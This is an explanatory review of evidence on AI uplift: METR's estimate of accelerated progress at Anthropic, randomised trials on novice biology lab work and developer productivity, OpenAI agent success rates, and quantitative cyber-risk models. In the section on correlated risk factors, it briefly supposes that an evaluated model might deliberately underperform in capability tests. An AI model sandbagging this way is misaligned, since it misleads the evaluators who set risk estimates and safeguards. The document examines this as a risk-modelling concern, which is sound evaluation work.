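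The interviews suggest that AI played a role, but not how large it was. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, and that with AI they try far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor, according to Brinsa. Anthropic's staff didn't agree on how much AI contributed. The researchers described AI mainly as an assistant, with early signs that it may soon make important contributions on its own.

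In informal Slack polls, staff voting with emoji estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express reports that this was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because individual productivity is not the same as a company's pace of progress. The two can differ widely even if the estimates are accurate. For example, if half of the time needed to develop a model goes to training runs that AI can't shorten, doing everything else 12 times as fast makes the whole process only about 1.8 times as fast.

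Forecasts depend on what caused the acceleration. Progress may settle at the new rate if hiring produced most of the acceleration, but if AI did, each better model could speed up work on the next one. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation and it is not confident in this conclusion. thezvi mentions a naive extrapolation in which full recursive self-improvement is less than a year away. The 1.9 figure isn't enough to support that by itself, because it describes a single change to a new rate. Forecasting continued acceleration would require evidence that the rate is still rising.

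Outsiders can't weigh most of the evidence on causes. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence it had found most informative. The cuts covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could still disclose that it had relied on this material and describe it in general terms, but it acknowledges that readers have to trust its judgement more than would be ideal.

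In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. His argument is plausible, since knowing what drives the speed-up would help anyone trying to copy it. But the redactions leave the public evidence stronger for the acceleration than for the claim that AI caused most of it, because METR could at least publish the index estimate and its range.

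## Comparing benchmark gains with effects on real work

The index behind METR's estimate for Anthropic measures how well models do on tests. People may gain less from a model than they would expect from its scores, because they ask it the wrong questions, miss its mistakes, or spend most of their time on work it can't do. The most direct way to measure the gain is a randomised trial, in which researchers randomly choose who works with AI, or which tasks people do with it. They then compare the results with a baseline, the results without AI. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average, so researchers can attribute a difference to AI if it is larger than chance would produce.

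### Novices in a biology laboratory

AI models outperform experts on some written tests of biology, which has raised concerns that they could help novices produce dangerous viruses. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether this ability helps people with hands-on laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet.

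The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They were told the goal of each task but not how to reach it. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

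The preregistered main outcome was completion of three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

This result does not rule out a large effect of AI in either direction. If the true success rate without AI is 6.6%, the interval is compatible with any rate with AI from 1.6%, which would make AI a serious handicap, to 17%, which would more than double the number of novices who succeed. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18.

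The trial had so little power because the tasks were harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, they calculate that a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would be an increase in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

More participants completed the individual tasks, so those results are more informative. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (*p* = 0.059). Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches that of the main result by coincidence.) The model gives an 86% probability that AI increases the chance of success.

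The researchers chose this combined analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than an outcome registered in advance. Its most useful result is the upper limit, which makes an average effect of more than 2.6 times per task look unlikely for these models and users. Other versions of the statistical model gave similar combined estimates. The AI group also got further through the work. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a higher share of its participants reached the step.

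One explanation for the gap between the written tests and the trial is that experts write the test questions in technical language, whereas novices may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, and heavier users did no better at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. During the trial, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped.

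### Experienced software developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial with 16 developers who had contributed to large open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs, and METR used a simulated coin flip to decide whether they could use AI for each one. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

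The researchers measured the change in working time as

*S* = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

and adjusted for how long the developers had expected each task to take. The result was +19%, so a task that takes 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it. The developers had predicted a reduction of 24%, and after the trial they still believed that AI had saved them 20%. Specialists in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%.

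The developers defined each task before the coin flip, so longer code, or the same work split into smaller pieces, could not be mistaken for higher productivity. That can happen in studies that count lines of code or completed changes. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. They do not claim that AI slows down developers in general, because the developers in this study knew their projects unusually well and the projects had strict quality standards.

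The slowdown can be reconciled with METR's time horizons, which put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about an hour and were rising quickly. The horizons are based on how long tasks take contractors new to the code, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on the issues METR gave to both. The trial's tasks took two hours on average, which at that ratio would be 10 to 36 hours for a contractor. The model would usually fail on tasks that long, and checking and repairing its attempts could easily take more time than they saved.

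METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, including 10 from the first, and more than 800 tasks. In its February update, METR (2026) reports these results:

| Trial and group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

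Both late-2025 intervals include zero. METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had kept tasks out of the trial that they did not want to do without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse.

A trial can miss most of AI's effect if developers withhold tasks that AI would speed up. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI cuts four of them to 30 minutes and doesn't change the other six, so the total falls from 20 hours to 14, a saving of 30%. If the developer withholds three of the four tasks that benefit, the total for the remaining seven falls from 14 hours to 12.5, a saving of only 11%.

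An outside analysis of the data supports this explanation. It estimated a 12% speed-up on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they were not allowed to use AI, and others found it hard to report their hours because they did unrelated work while an agent ran.

METR therefore thinks that the true speed-up was probably larger than the one it measured, but calls the data "only very weak evidence" of its size. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) puts it more strongly, saying the same data suggest that newer models cause "material acceleration". That conclusion also relies on METR's interviews and the likely direction of the bias, because the estimates alone don't establish it.

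The biology trial and the developer trials all tested models that newer ones have since replaced. The novices worked mainly with models such as Claude Opus 4 and o3. GPT-5 became available to them only in the last two weeks or so, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last few days. By the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, the best model's estimated time horizon was already several times as long as GPT-5's. The upper limit of 2.6 times applies only to mid-2025 models, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate of risk. Users may also get better at obtaining help from AI, since only 44% of the developers in METR's first trial had used Cursor before.

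Repeating the trials with each new model would be slow, and few software developers may still be willing to work without AI. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks that developers don't choose, and assigning each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. This last design would stop developers from withholding particular tasks, but would probably deter even more of those who rely on AI.

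### Success rates on OpenAI's research tasks

Companies can also study what their employees already do with AI. OpenAI looks at tasks that its researchers give to coding agents. It estimates how long each task would take a person and how often the agents complete such tasks on their own. For tasks of two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

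These are real tasks, which is a major advantage over a benchmark. But there is no comparison group without AI, the human times are estimates, and researchers choose what to delegate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in what they delegate may explain part of the improvement.

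A change in the mix of tasks could have a large effect on the overall success rate, because rates range from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, also reports success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments to train and test models. In an invented example with only two types of task, a change in the mix can produce the whole apparent improvement or hide a real one.

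| | Success on routine tasks | Success on hard tasks | Share of routine tasks | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 70% | 10% | 22% | 23% |
| October, same agents, easier mix | 70% | 10% | 60% | 46% |
| October, better agents, harder mix | 80% | 20% | 5% | 23% |

OpenAI reports success rates separately for each range of task length, so a switch from long tasks to short ones would not explain the rise within each range. But routine and difficult tasks can take the same time, so the mix within a range may still have changed. Analysts could correct for this by applying October's success rate for each type of task to March's mix of tasks.

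The direction of the bias is uncertain. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers gave agents increasingly complex work between January and August. If tasks also became more complex within each range of task lengths, the published rates understate the improvement.

The results also depend on what counts as success. OpenAI's first report, from September, counted some tasks as successes even though a person had helped. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. The November figures are for tasks that agents completed on their own, and OpenAI also changed its method, so the two reports' figures don't form a single series.

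The Rundown AI notes that the September charts also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If agents clearly succeed on 35 of 100 tasks, clearly fail on 41, and have uncertain outcomes on the other 24, the published rate is 35 out of 76, or 46%. The true rate could be from 35% to 59%.

Even an accurate success rate would not measure uplift. An agent's success saves little time if checking the result takes almost as long as doing the task, and a failure can waste hours. By October, agents were running for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, but running time doesn't measure how much research gets done. OpenAI's active experimenters each ran a record number of experiments in August, but they also had more computing power then, so the increase can't be credited to agents alone.

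OpenAI's researchers value the agents. In one survey, 27 of 28 preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. In another, the median researcher would have given up 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the agents for three months. But these answers are weak evidence of how much the agents speed up research, because the developers in METR's first trial also liked AI and misjudged its effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points.

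### Tasks that require judgement

OpenAI's researchers still credit people with most of the main ideas behind the company's latest models, including every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers on the first stage of training said they developed ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Choosing which ideas to pursue is hard to test with a benchmark, because there is no quick way to check whether a choice was right.

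METR included work of this kind in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR researchers scored the designs. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, METR's employees found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The summary also quotes METR as rating newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

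These two statements are compatible if the bar is lower than practical usefulness, or if the first statement doesn't cover the newest models' designs. Models would then have improved over the year without yet replacing a person who designs evaluations. The size of the improvement is hard to state because a change between two verbal grades can't be expressed as a doubling time, and different graders may set the bar in different places. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

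METR had used a similar test of argument before. Its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, which METR (2026) summarised in September, included conceptual arguments with human ratings and a low-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 documented steps.

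The speedrun resembles a benchmark because anyone can check the training time, but it also resembles open research because nobody knows in advance which ideas will reduce it. METR used it to compare models with people by cost, using the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a model and a person achieve the same improvement. The model is the cheaper choice only below that budget.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive* reports that people needed about 16 hours of work, worth $2,500, to cut training time by 1%. METR considers this figure very uncertain. METR gave each of six models up to $10,000 and a program that people had already optimised heavily. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvement beyond random variation, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged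 from zero to $3,300.

A maintainer of the contest thought that about 70% of the models' ideas could be used in principle, though many were unoriginal. This agrees with OpenAI's experience that agents contribute more to carrying out research than to deciding its direction. METR tested these models before GPT-6 Astra came out, so newer models may do better.

### Naam's case against the benchmark trends

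In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, technology writer Ramez Naam uses the data from OpenAI and similar data from Google to argue that benchmark trends greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. Naam thinks forecasters built reasonable models when they had no data on real use, but should now abandon them.

He first describes how people use METR's chart. Influential forecasts, including the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, measure progress towards superintelligence by the length of tasks AI can complete. In METR's data, the 80% horizon rose from a few seconds in 2020 to four hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Analysts extend this series to newer models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, where a gain of about five points has corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon.

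METR's defence is that it never offered its horizons as a measure of ordinary work. Naam acknowledges this, and that *AI 2027* warned of a possible gap between benchmark times and real ones. The defence is sound for METR's measurements, but it does not justify basing forecasts about jobs or research directly on the chart.

Naam next argues that benchmarks select for tasks unlike real work. METR agrees that its own tasks differ from real work. In a list that Witkin quotes, METR says they involve no other agents, rarely require careful use of a limited resource, and rarely punish mistakes. But a benchmark can overstate ability and still get the rate of improvement right, as METR's 2025 results on messier tasks suggest.

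Those results may not hold for newer models, because developers now train them heavily on problems whose answers software can check. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautions that the same speed-up may not have occurred in work that is harder to check. Naam's point about selection is therefore well supported for how capable models are, but unsettled for how fast they are improving.

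His case rests mainly on the size of the gap between the time horizons predicted from the capabilities index and those found on real work. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faulty tools. The predicted horizons are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

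Much of this gap could arise because the time estimates assume people with different expertise. METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who knows the code, adjusting for that ratio reduces a 33-fold gap to between 2-fold and 7-fold. Naam replies that the difference in expertise explains a factor of 10 at most. METR's ratio comes from only four issues, which are too few to settle the disagreement.

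The factor of 33 also compares real work with a prediction rather than a measurement. It implies an 80% horizon of almost nine hours for OpenAI's models, but the longest measured value Naam cites is four hours, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. The true gap is probably larger, since OpenAI's October models are newer than Mythos Preview. A substantial gap is not in dispute, as OpenAI itself reports that its models do worse on tasks set by its employees than on METR's original ones.

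Naam's most important claim for forecasting is that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. A constant 33-fold gap would delay the forecasts by only five doublings, or less than two years at four months per doubling, but a growing gap would delay them much longer.

This claim depends heavily on the choice of 80%. The table below applies METR's logistic curve to OpenAI's published rates and assumes that every task takes the geometric midpoint of its time range (2.8 or 5.7 hours).

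| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2-to-4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% | – |
| Success on 4-to-8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% | – |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The same data imply slow growth at an 80% success rate and fast growth at 50%, where the doubling time is close to the roughly four months that analysts have estimated from METR's tasks. The curve became flatter between March and October because agents improved greatly on long tasks but, by this calculation, still fail many short ones. Such failures matter to anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised, so Naam's 80% standard is reasonable. But the slow growth he finds does not mean that agents' ability to do longer work has stalled.

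This calculation is rough. It uses only two ranges of task length, both far above the 80% horizons. Rounding in the published percentages could put the March figure anywhere from 9 to 17 minutes. Naam used more detailed monthly data, but changes in what researchers delegate can affect those data too. If people give better agents harder tasks, the measured horizon will grow more slowly than the agents improve.

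Naam's data also don't show whether AI is speeding up AI research, since agents that need supervision and handle only short tasks could still save researchers a lot of time. METR's estimate that Anthropic's rate of progress has roughly doubled is the strongest evidence of a change. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR had ruled out training compute as a cause, but other inputs, such as staff, may have contributed.

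Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR estimated the effect on researchers more directly. Anthropic had reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Under several standard economic models, Kwa calculated that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree. Kwa assumes that each line of code is as useful and as concise as before. Becker and colleagues avoided this assumption by fixing the tasks before deciding who could use AI.

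## Quantitative risk models and their sensitivity to assumptions

Estimating risk requires more than measuring uplift, even if the measurement is perfect. If an AI model doubles the chance that a cyberattack succeeds, the added loss also depends on how many attackers there are, how often they try and how much damage each success does. A quantitative risk model therefore estimates each factor separately and then combines them. Tests can inform only some of the factors, so experts have to estimate the rest.

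Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a six-step method for turning a benchmark score into an expected loss. They developed it at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, and largely the same team then applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

### From a benchmark score to an expected loss

The right-hand column of the table applies the six steps to an invented case.

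| Step | What the analyst does | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scenario | Choose an attacker, a target and a type of attack | Small criminal groups extort money from companies |
| 2. Factors | Split the risk into parts that experts can estimate | Attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success, damage per success |
| 3. Baseline | Estimate each factor without AI | 1,000 × 2 × 1% × $1m = $20m a year |
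| 4. Indicators | Choose a relevant benchmark for each factor | Security tasks ranked by difficulty |
| 5. Uplift | Have experts map benchmark results to each factor | The factors grow to 1.2, 1.5, 2 and 1.1 times their baseline values |
| 6. Aggregation | Combine the estimates and their uncertainty | 1,200 × 3 × 2% × $1.1m = $79.2m a year |

AI adds $59.2 million a year to the loss in this case. No single uplift is larger than 2, but together they multiply the loss by almost 4. An evaluator who studied only the success rate would expect the loss to double.

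Analysts can't model every scenario. In their cyber example, Murray and colleagues start with 560 combinations of attacker, target and attack type, and keep those that are historically common, plausible and likely to change with AI. This favours attacks that have happened before. They acknowledge this as a limitation but consider it acceptable for a forecast of the next 12 months.

Splitting a scenario into smaller parts makes each one easier to estimate, but the errors multiply. Suppose an attack requires five steps, each with a 40% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded. The whole attack then succeeds 1% of the time (0.4⁵). If experts put each step at 46%, the result is 2%. Overestimating each step by six percentage points therefore has as much effect as the doubling attributed to AI in the invented case. A detailed model can also omit routes to success that an expert would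 have allowed for in a single overall estimate.

The baseline comes from incident reports, historical rates and expert review. To check whether a reviewer would notice mistakes, the researchers falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons for those three. He objected to all of them, which is encouraging, but the researchers tested only one person.

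The method uses benchmarks as indicators because evaluators can easily rerun them on each new AI model, unlike randomised uplift trials. The benchmark's tasks must be ranked by difficulty, because experts estimate an attacker's chance of completing a given step based on the hardest task the attacker's AI model can solve. A model can solve a task if it succeeds more than nine times out of ten on that task and on easier ones. The experts give estimates for about five tasks, and the analyst interpolates between them to draw a curve. Evaluators can then look up the estimate for a new AI model without consulting the experts again.

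Expert elicitation means collecting and combining expert judgements by a formal procedure. In a Delphi study, experts make estimates separately, receive feedback on the group's answers and revise their own. Murray and colleagues use a version with a discussion between two rounds of estimates. For each value, the experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The researchers fit a probability distribution to each set of answers.

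### Monte Carlo simulation and the sources of uncertainty

The $79.2 million in the invented case is a product of four best guesses, with no indication of how uncertain they are. Monte Carlo simulation supplies this by drawing a random value for every factor from its distribution, calculating the loss and repeating the procedure thousands of times. Three draws might look like this:

| Attackers | Attempts each | Chance of success | Damage per success | Yearly loss |
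|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,050 | 3.9 | 1.3% | $1.6m | $85m |
| 1,400 | 2.5 | 4.1% | $0.9m | $129m |
| 1,150 | 3.2 | 0.9% | $0.7m | $23m |

The spread of the results shows how uncertain the loss is. If the factors are lognormal and independent of each other, a formula gives the same answer without simulation. The variance of the logarithm of the loss is the sum of the variances of the factors' logarithms:

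0.2² + 0.3² + 0.6² + 0.5² = 0.74

The numbers being squared are log standard deviations, which measure each factor's relative uncertainty. A value of 0.6 means that about two-thirds of the draws fall within a factor of 1.8 (*e*^0.6) of the median. Dividing each square by 0.74 gives the factor's share of the uncertainty, which can differ greatly from its share of the uplift.

| Factor | Uplift | Share of the uplift | Log standard deviation | Share of the log-variance |
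|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 1.2 | 13% | 0.2 | 5% |
| Attempts per attacker | 1.5 | 29% | 0.3 | 12% |
| Chance of success | 2 | 50% | 0.6 | 49% |
| Damage per success | 1.1 | 7% | 0.5 | 34% |

(The shares of the uplift use logarithms, because the uplifts multiply.)

If $79.2 million is the median, 90% of the simulated losses fall between $19 million and $326 million. The mean is higher, at $115 million, because the largest losses are much further from the median than the smallest are. Two analysts using the same model could therefore report figures 45% apart if one gave the median and the other the mean.

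Better evidence about the chance of success would reduce the uncertainty most. Halving the log standard deviation of the chance of success narrows the 90% interval to between $26 million and $245 million, while halving that of the number of attackers hardly changes the interval ($20 million to $317 million). Damage per success also deserves attention. AI barely affects it in this case, but an analyst who investigated only the factors that AI changes most would overlook a third of the uncertainty.

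Murray and colleagues' simulation accounts for uncertainty about the factors, but not for random variation from year to year. This variation matters little in the hypothetical example, where 72 successful attacks are expected a year and chance would typically move the number by eight or nine. It matters far more for an event expected once a decade.

### What correlation changes

The sum of 0.74 assumes that the factors are independent. When two factors are correlated, the log-variance gains the term 2*ρσ₁σ₂*, where *ρ* is the correlation between their logarithms and *σ₁* and *σ₂* are their log standard deviations. The median loss is still $79.2 million in every row below.

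| Correlation | Log-variance | 90% interval | Mean loss | Chance of a loss above $500m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | $19m to $326m | $115m | 1.6% |
| 0.5 between attackers and success | 0.86 | $17m to $364m | $122m | 2.3% |
| 0.5 between every pair | 1.65 | $10m to $655m | $181m | 7.6% |
| −0.5 between success and damage | 0.44 | $27m to $236m | $99m | 0.3% |

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models leave out the correlation in the second row, even though more people would probably attempt an attack that is more likely to work. In the invented case, leaving it out has little effect because the number of attackers is fairly certain. Success rates could also be negatively correlated with losses per victim, because attackers might succeed more often by picking small, poorly defended victims who have less to lose. The range of losses would then be narrower.

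The third row has the largest effect, and a common cause could produce it. If evaluators elicited the AI model's abilities badly, or the model deliberately underperformed in the test, experts would base all four uplifts on a score that is too low, and every factor would be wrong in the same direction. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of such a failure would matter more than any other parameter if their models included it. A common cause also weakens the case for studying the factors one at a time. In the third row, 55% of the log-variance comes from the factors moving together, and better elicitation might reduce the variance more than any amount of data on a single factor.

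The experts' outlooks are another source of correlation. One expert might expect AI to multiply each of four factors by 1.1, and another might expect it to double them. Multiplying each expert's estimates together gives a total uplift of 1.5 for the first and 16 for the second, with an average of 8.7. Choosing an expert at random for each factor lowers the average to 5.8 and produces mostly combinations that neither expert believes. The method's simulation therefore takes all the values in a draw from the same expert.

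### Nine models of cyber risk

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. The model for each scenario multiplies the same four factors as the invented case. The indicators are Cybench, a set of security puzzles ranked by how quickly the fastest human team solved them, and BountyBench, which uses real software vulnerabilities. BountyBench has no reliable difficulty ranking, so the researchers built one with an LLM and had an expert check part of it.

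They compared the expected yearly loss without AI to the loss with the best AI of October 2025 and with a hypothetical AI that saturates both benchmarks. For both AI scenarios, they assumed that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders do not respond with new measures.

Human experts estimated the uplift in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to estimate ten factors at five levels of difficulty, giving a best guess, a range and reasons for each of the 50 estimates, and revise them after an online workshop. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used five simulated experts, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 prompted with different professional profiles. A human expert checked the simulated answers for implausible values.

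In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of the time increased the expected loss. The largest relative increase was for phishing by amateurs. An AI that saturates the benchmarks increased losses much further. No single factor drove the increases across scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

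In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the expected loss fell. The simulated experts argued that the AI of 2025 could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But the researchers think part of the decrease comes from how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. For quantities such as damage, the method fits a distribution with this mean:

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

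Suppose the baseline damage is most likely $1 million, with a range of $0.5 million to $10 million, which gives a mean of $2.4 million. A simulated expert estimates that AI raises the most likely damage to $1.2 million, but gives a range of only $0.5 million to $3 million. The mean falls to $1.4 million, although the expert predicted more damage in a typical attack.

The study's charts show the middle half of the simulated losses, a much narrower range than a 90% interval. In the invented case, the middle half runs from $44 million to $142 million. The charts also divide the losses by the average baseline loss, which leaves out uncertainty about the baseline. For the human experts, the distribution was so lopsided that its mean lay above the middle half. If it were lognormal, the top of its 90% interval would be at least 85 times the bottom.

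### Human and simulated experts

The two groups can be compared on the one scenario they both estimated.

| | Simulated experts compared with the nine human experts |
|---|---|
| Probabilities of success | Within 6% on average, and never more than 15% apart |
| Quantities (attackers, attempts, damage) | Often lower, by up to 70% |
| Increase in the total loss | Much smaller, in places by more than a factor of ten |
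| Response to harder benchmark tasks | Sometimes predicted less harm, while the humans' total always rose |
| Uncertainty about more capable AI | No clear pattern, while the humans' uncertainty grew |

The close agreement on probabilities is only limited reassurance, because the model multiplies its quantities. If a simulated expert's estimates for two quantities are each 70% lower than a human's, the estimated loss is about one-eleventh as large. The human experts also predicted more harm, even though the AI they considered was weaker on one benchmark, Cybench. To represent the best AI of October 2025 on that benchmark, the human version used a puzzle that the fastest team had solved in 11 minutes, while the simulated version used one that had taken 43 minutes.

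Human experts worked on only one scenario, so the estimated losses in the other eight may be systematically too low. That assumes the nine experts were closer to the truth, which nobody has established. They disagreed far more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. One expert gave a value that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently because they had overlooked it, and another gave the same answer for every task regardless of difficulty.

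Murray and colleagues also tested whether experts whose guesses were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they should. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts, with a mean of 0.38, so some were probably consistently overconfident or too cautious. The test can't detect an error that the whole group shares.

People who understand both AI and the threat are scarce and expensive, so participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) wanted to investigate simulated experts, though some worried about the lack of validation. The workshop also left open whether superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, can judge how much an AI capability helps with a specific step of a cyberattack. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) focuses on evaluating panels of simulated experts rather than applying them directly to risk models.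 One earlier study it reviews found only a moderate correlation between AI and human ratings of scenarios.

Broader questions make a larger human panel possible. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recruited 272 experts, who estimated how severe the harm from various AI risks would be over five years. One careless answer has little effect in a panel that large. But the experts estimated severity directly, so when two of them disagree, readers can't tell from the estimates whether they differ about the number of attackers, the success rate or the damage.

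Risk estimates are harder to base on evidence in biology than in cybersecurity. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that cyber experts can draw on decades of breach reports and vulnerability databases, while biosecurity experts have to reason about attacks that have never happened. The nine cyber models are therefore a relatively favourable case for expert elicitation.

### When the indicator benchmark saturates

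The curve that links a benchmark to a risk factor ends at the hardest task the experts considered. Suppose they estimate that an attack succeeds 1.2% of the time with an AI that can solve only the easiest task, 2% with one that can solve the middle task, and 3% with one that can solve the hardest. A new AI model that solves every task gets an estimate of 3%, and so does its successor, even if it is far more capable. The successor's estimate is therefore only a lower limit, unless greater capability makes attacks less likely to succeed.

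Each factor in the nine cyber models depends on either Cybench or BountyBench, and one benchmark may saturate before the other. In October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the Cybench tasks that Anthropic had run, while the best published BountyBench score was 12.5%. If Cybench saturates first, the factors that depend on it will stop rising while those that depend on BountyBench continue to rise. The BountyBench factors will then seem to be driving the growth in risk, even if AI is helping attackers equally with both groups.

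Saturation also moves the estimate to the least certain part of the curve. Once AI models can solve the hardest tasks, the estimate depends on the nine experts' answers about such an AI. No such system existed when they answered, and they disagreed most about its effect on quantities.

Converting scores into risk levels causes problems well before a benchmark is saturated. The best AI system on BountyBench solved five of the 47 tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. The method assumes that an AI that solves a hard task also solves all the easier ones, which was not true here. Murray and colleagues added up the five ranks to get 113. They then treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, because the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105 and including the next would exceed 113. Counting the solved tasks instead would have credited it with the five easiest.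 Both rules are conventions, but the choice between them affects every factor linked to the benchmark.

Replacing a saturated benchmark means asking the experts again, which can take up to a month of part-time work for a single risk model. An alternative is to combine several benchmarks into one capability scale, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does. Murray and colleagues plan to explore models of this kind. A common scale would remain useful for longer, but it would make the experts' task more abstract, because it is easier to imagine what an attacker could do with an AI that solves a particular puzzle than with one that scores 165 on an index.

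### The disputed baseline

The baseline matters most when a company or government defines an unacceptable risk in dollars. If the yearly loss without AI is $4 million instead of $20 million, the same uplift of 3.96 adds $12 million instead of $59 million. Published estimates of the yearly cost of all cybercrime range from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars.

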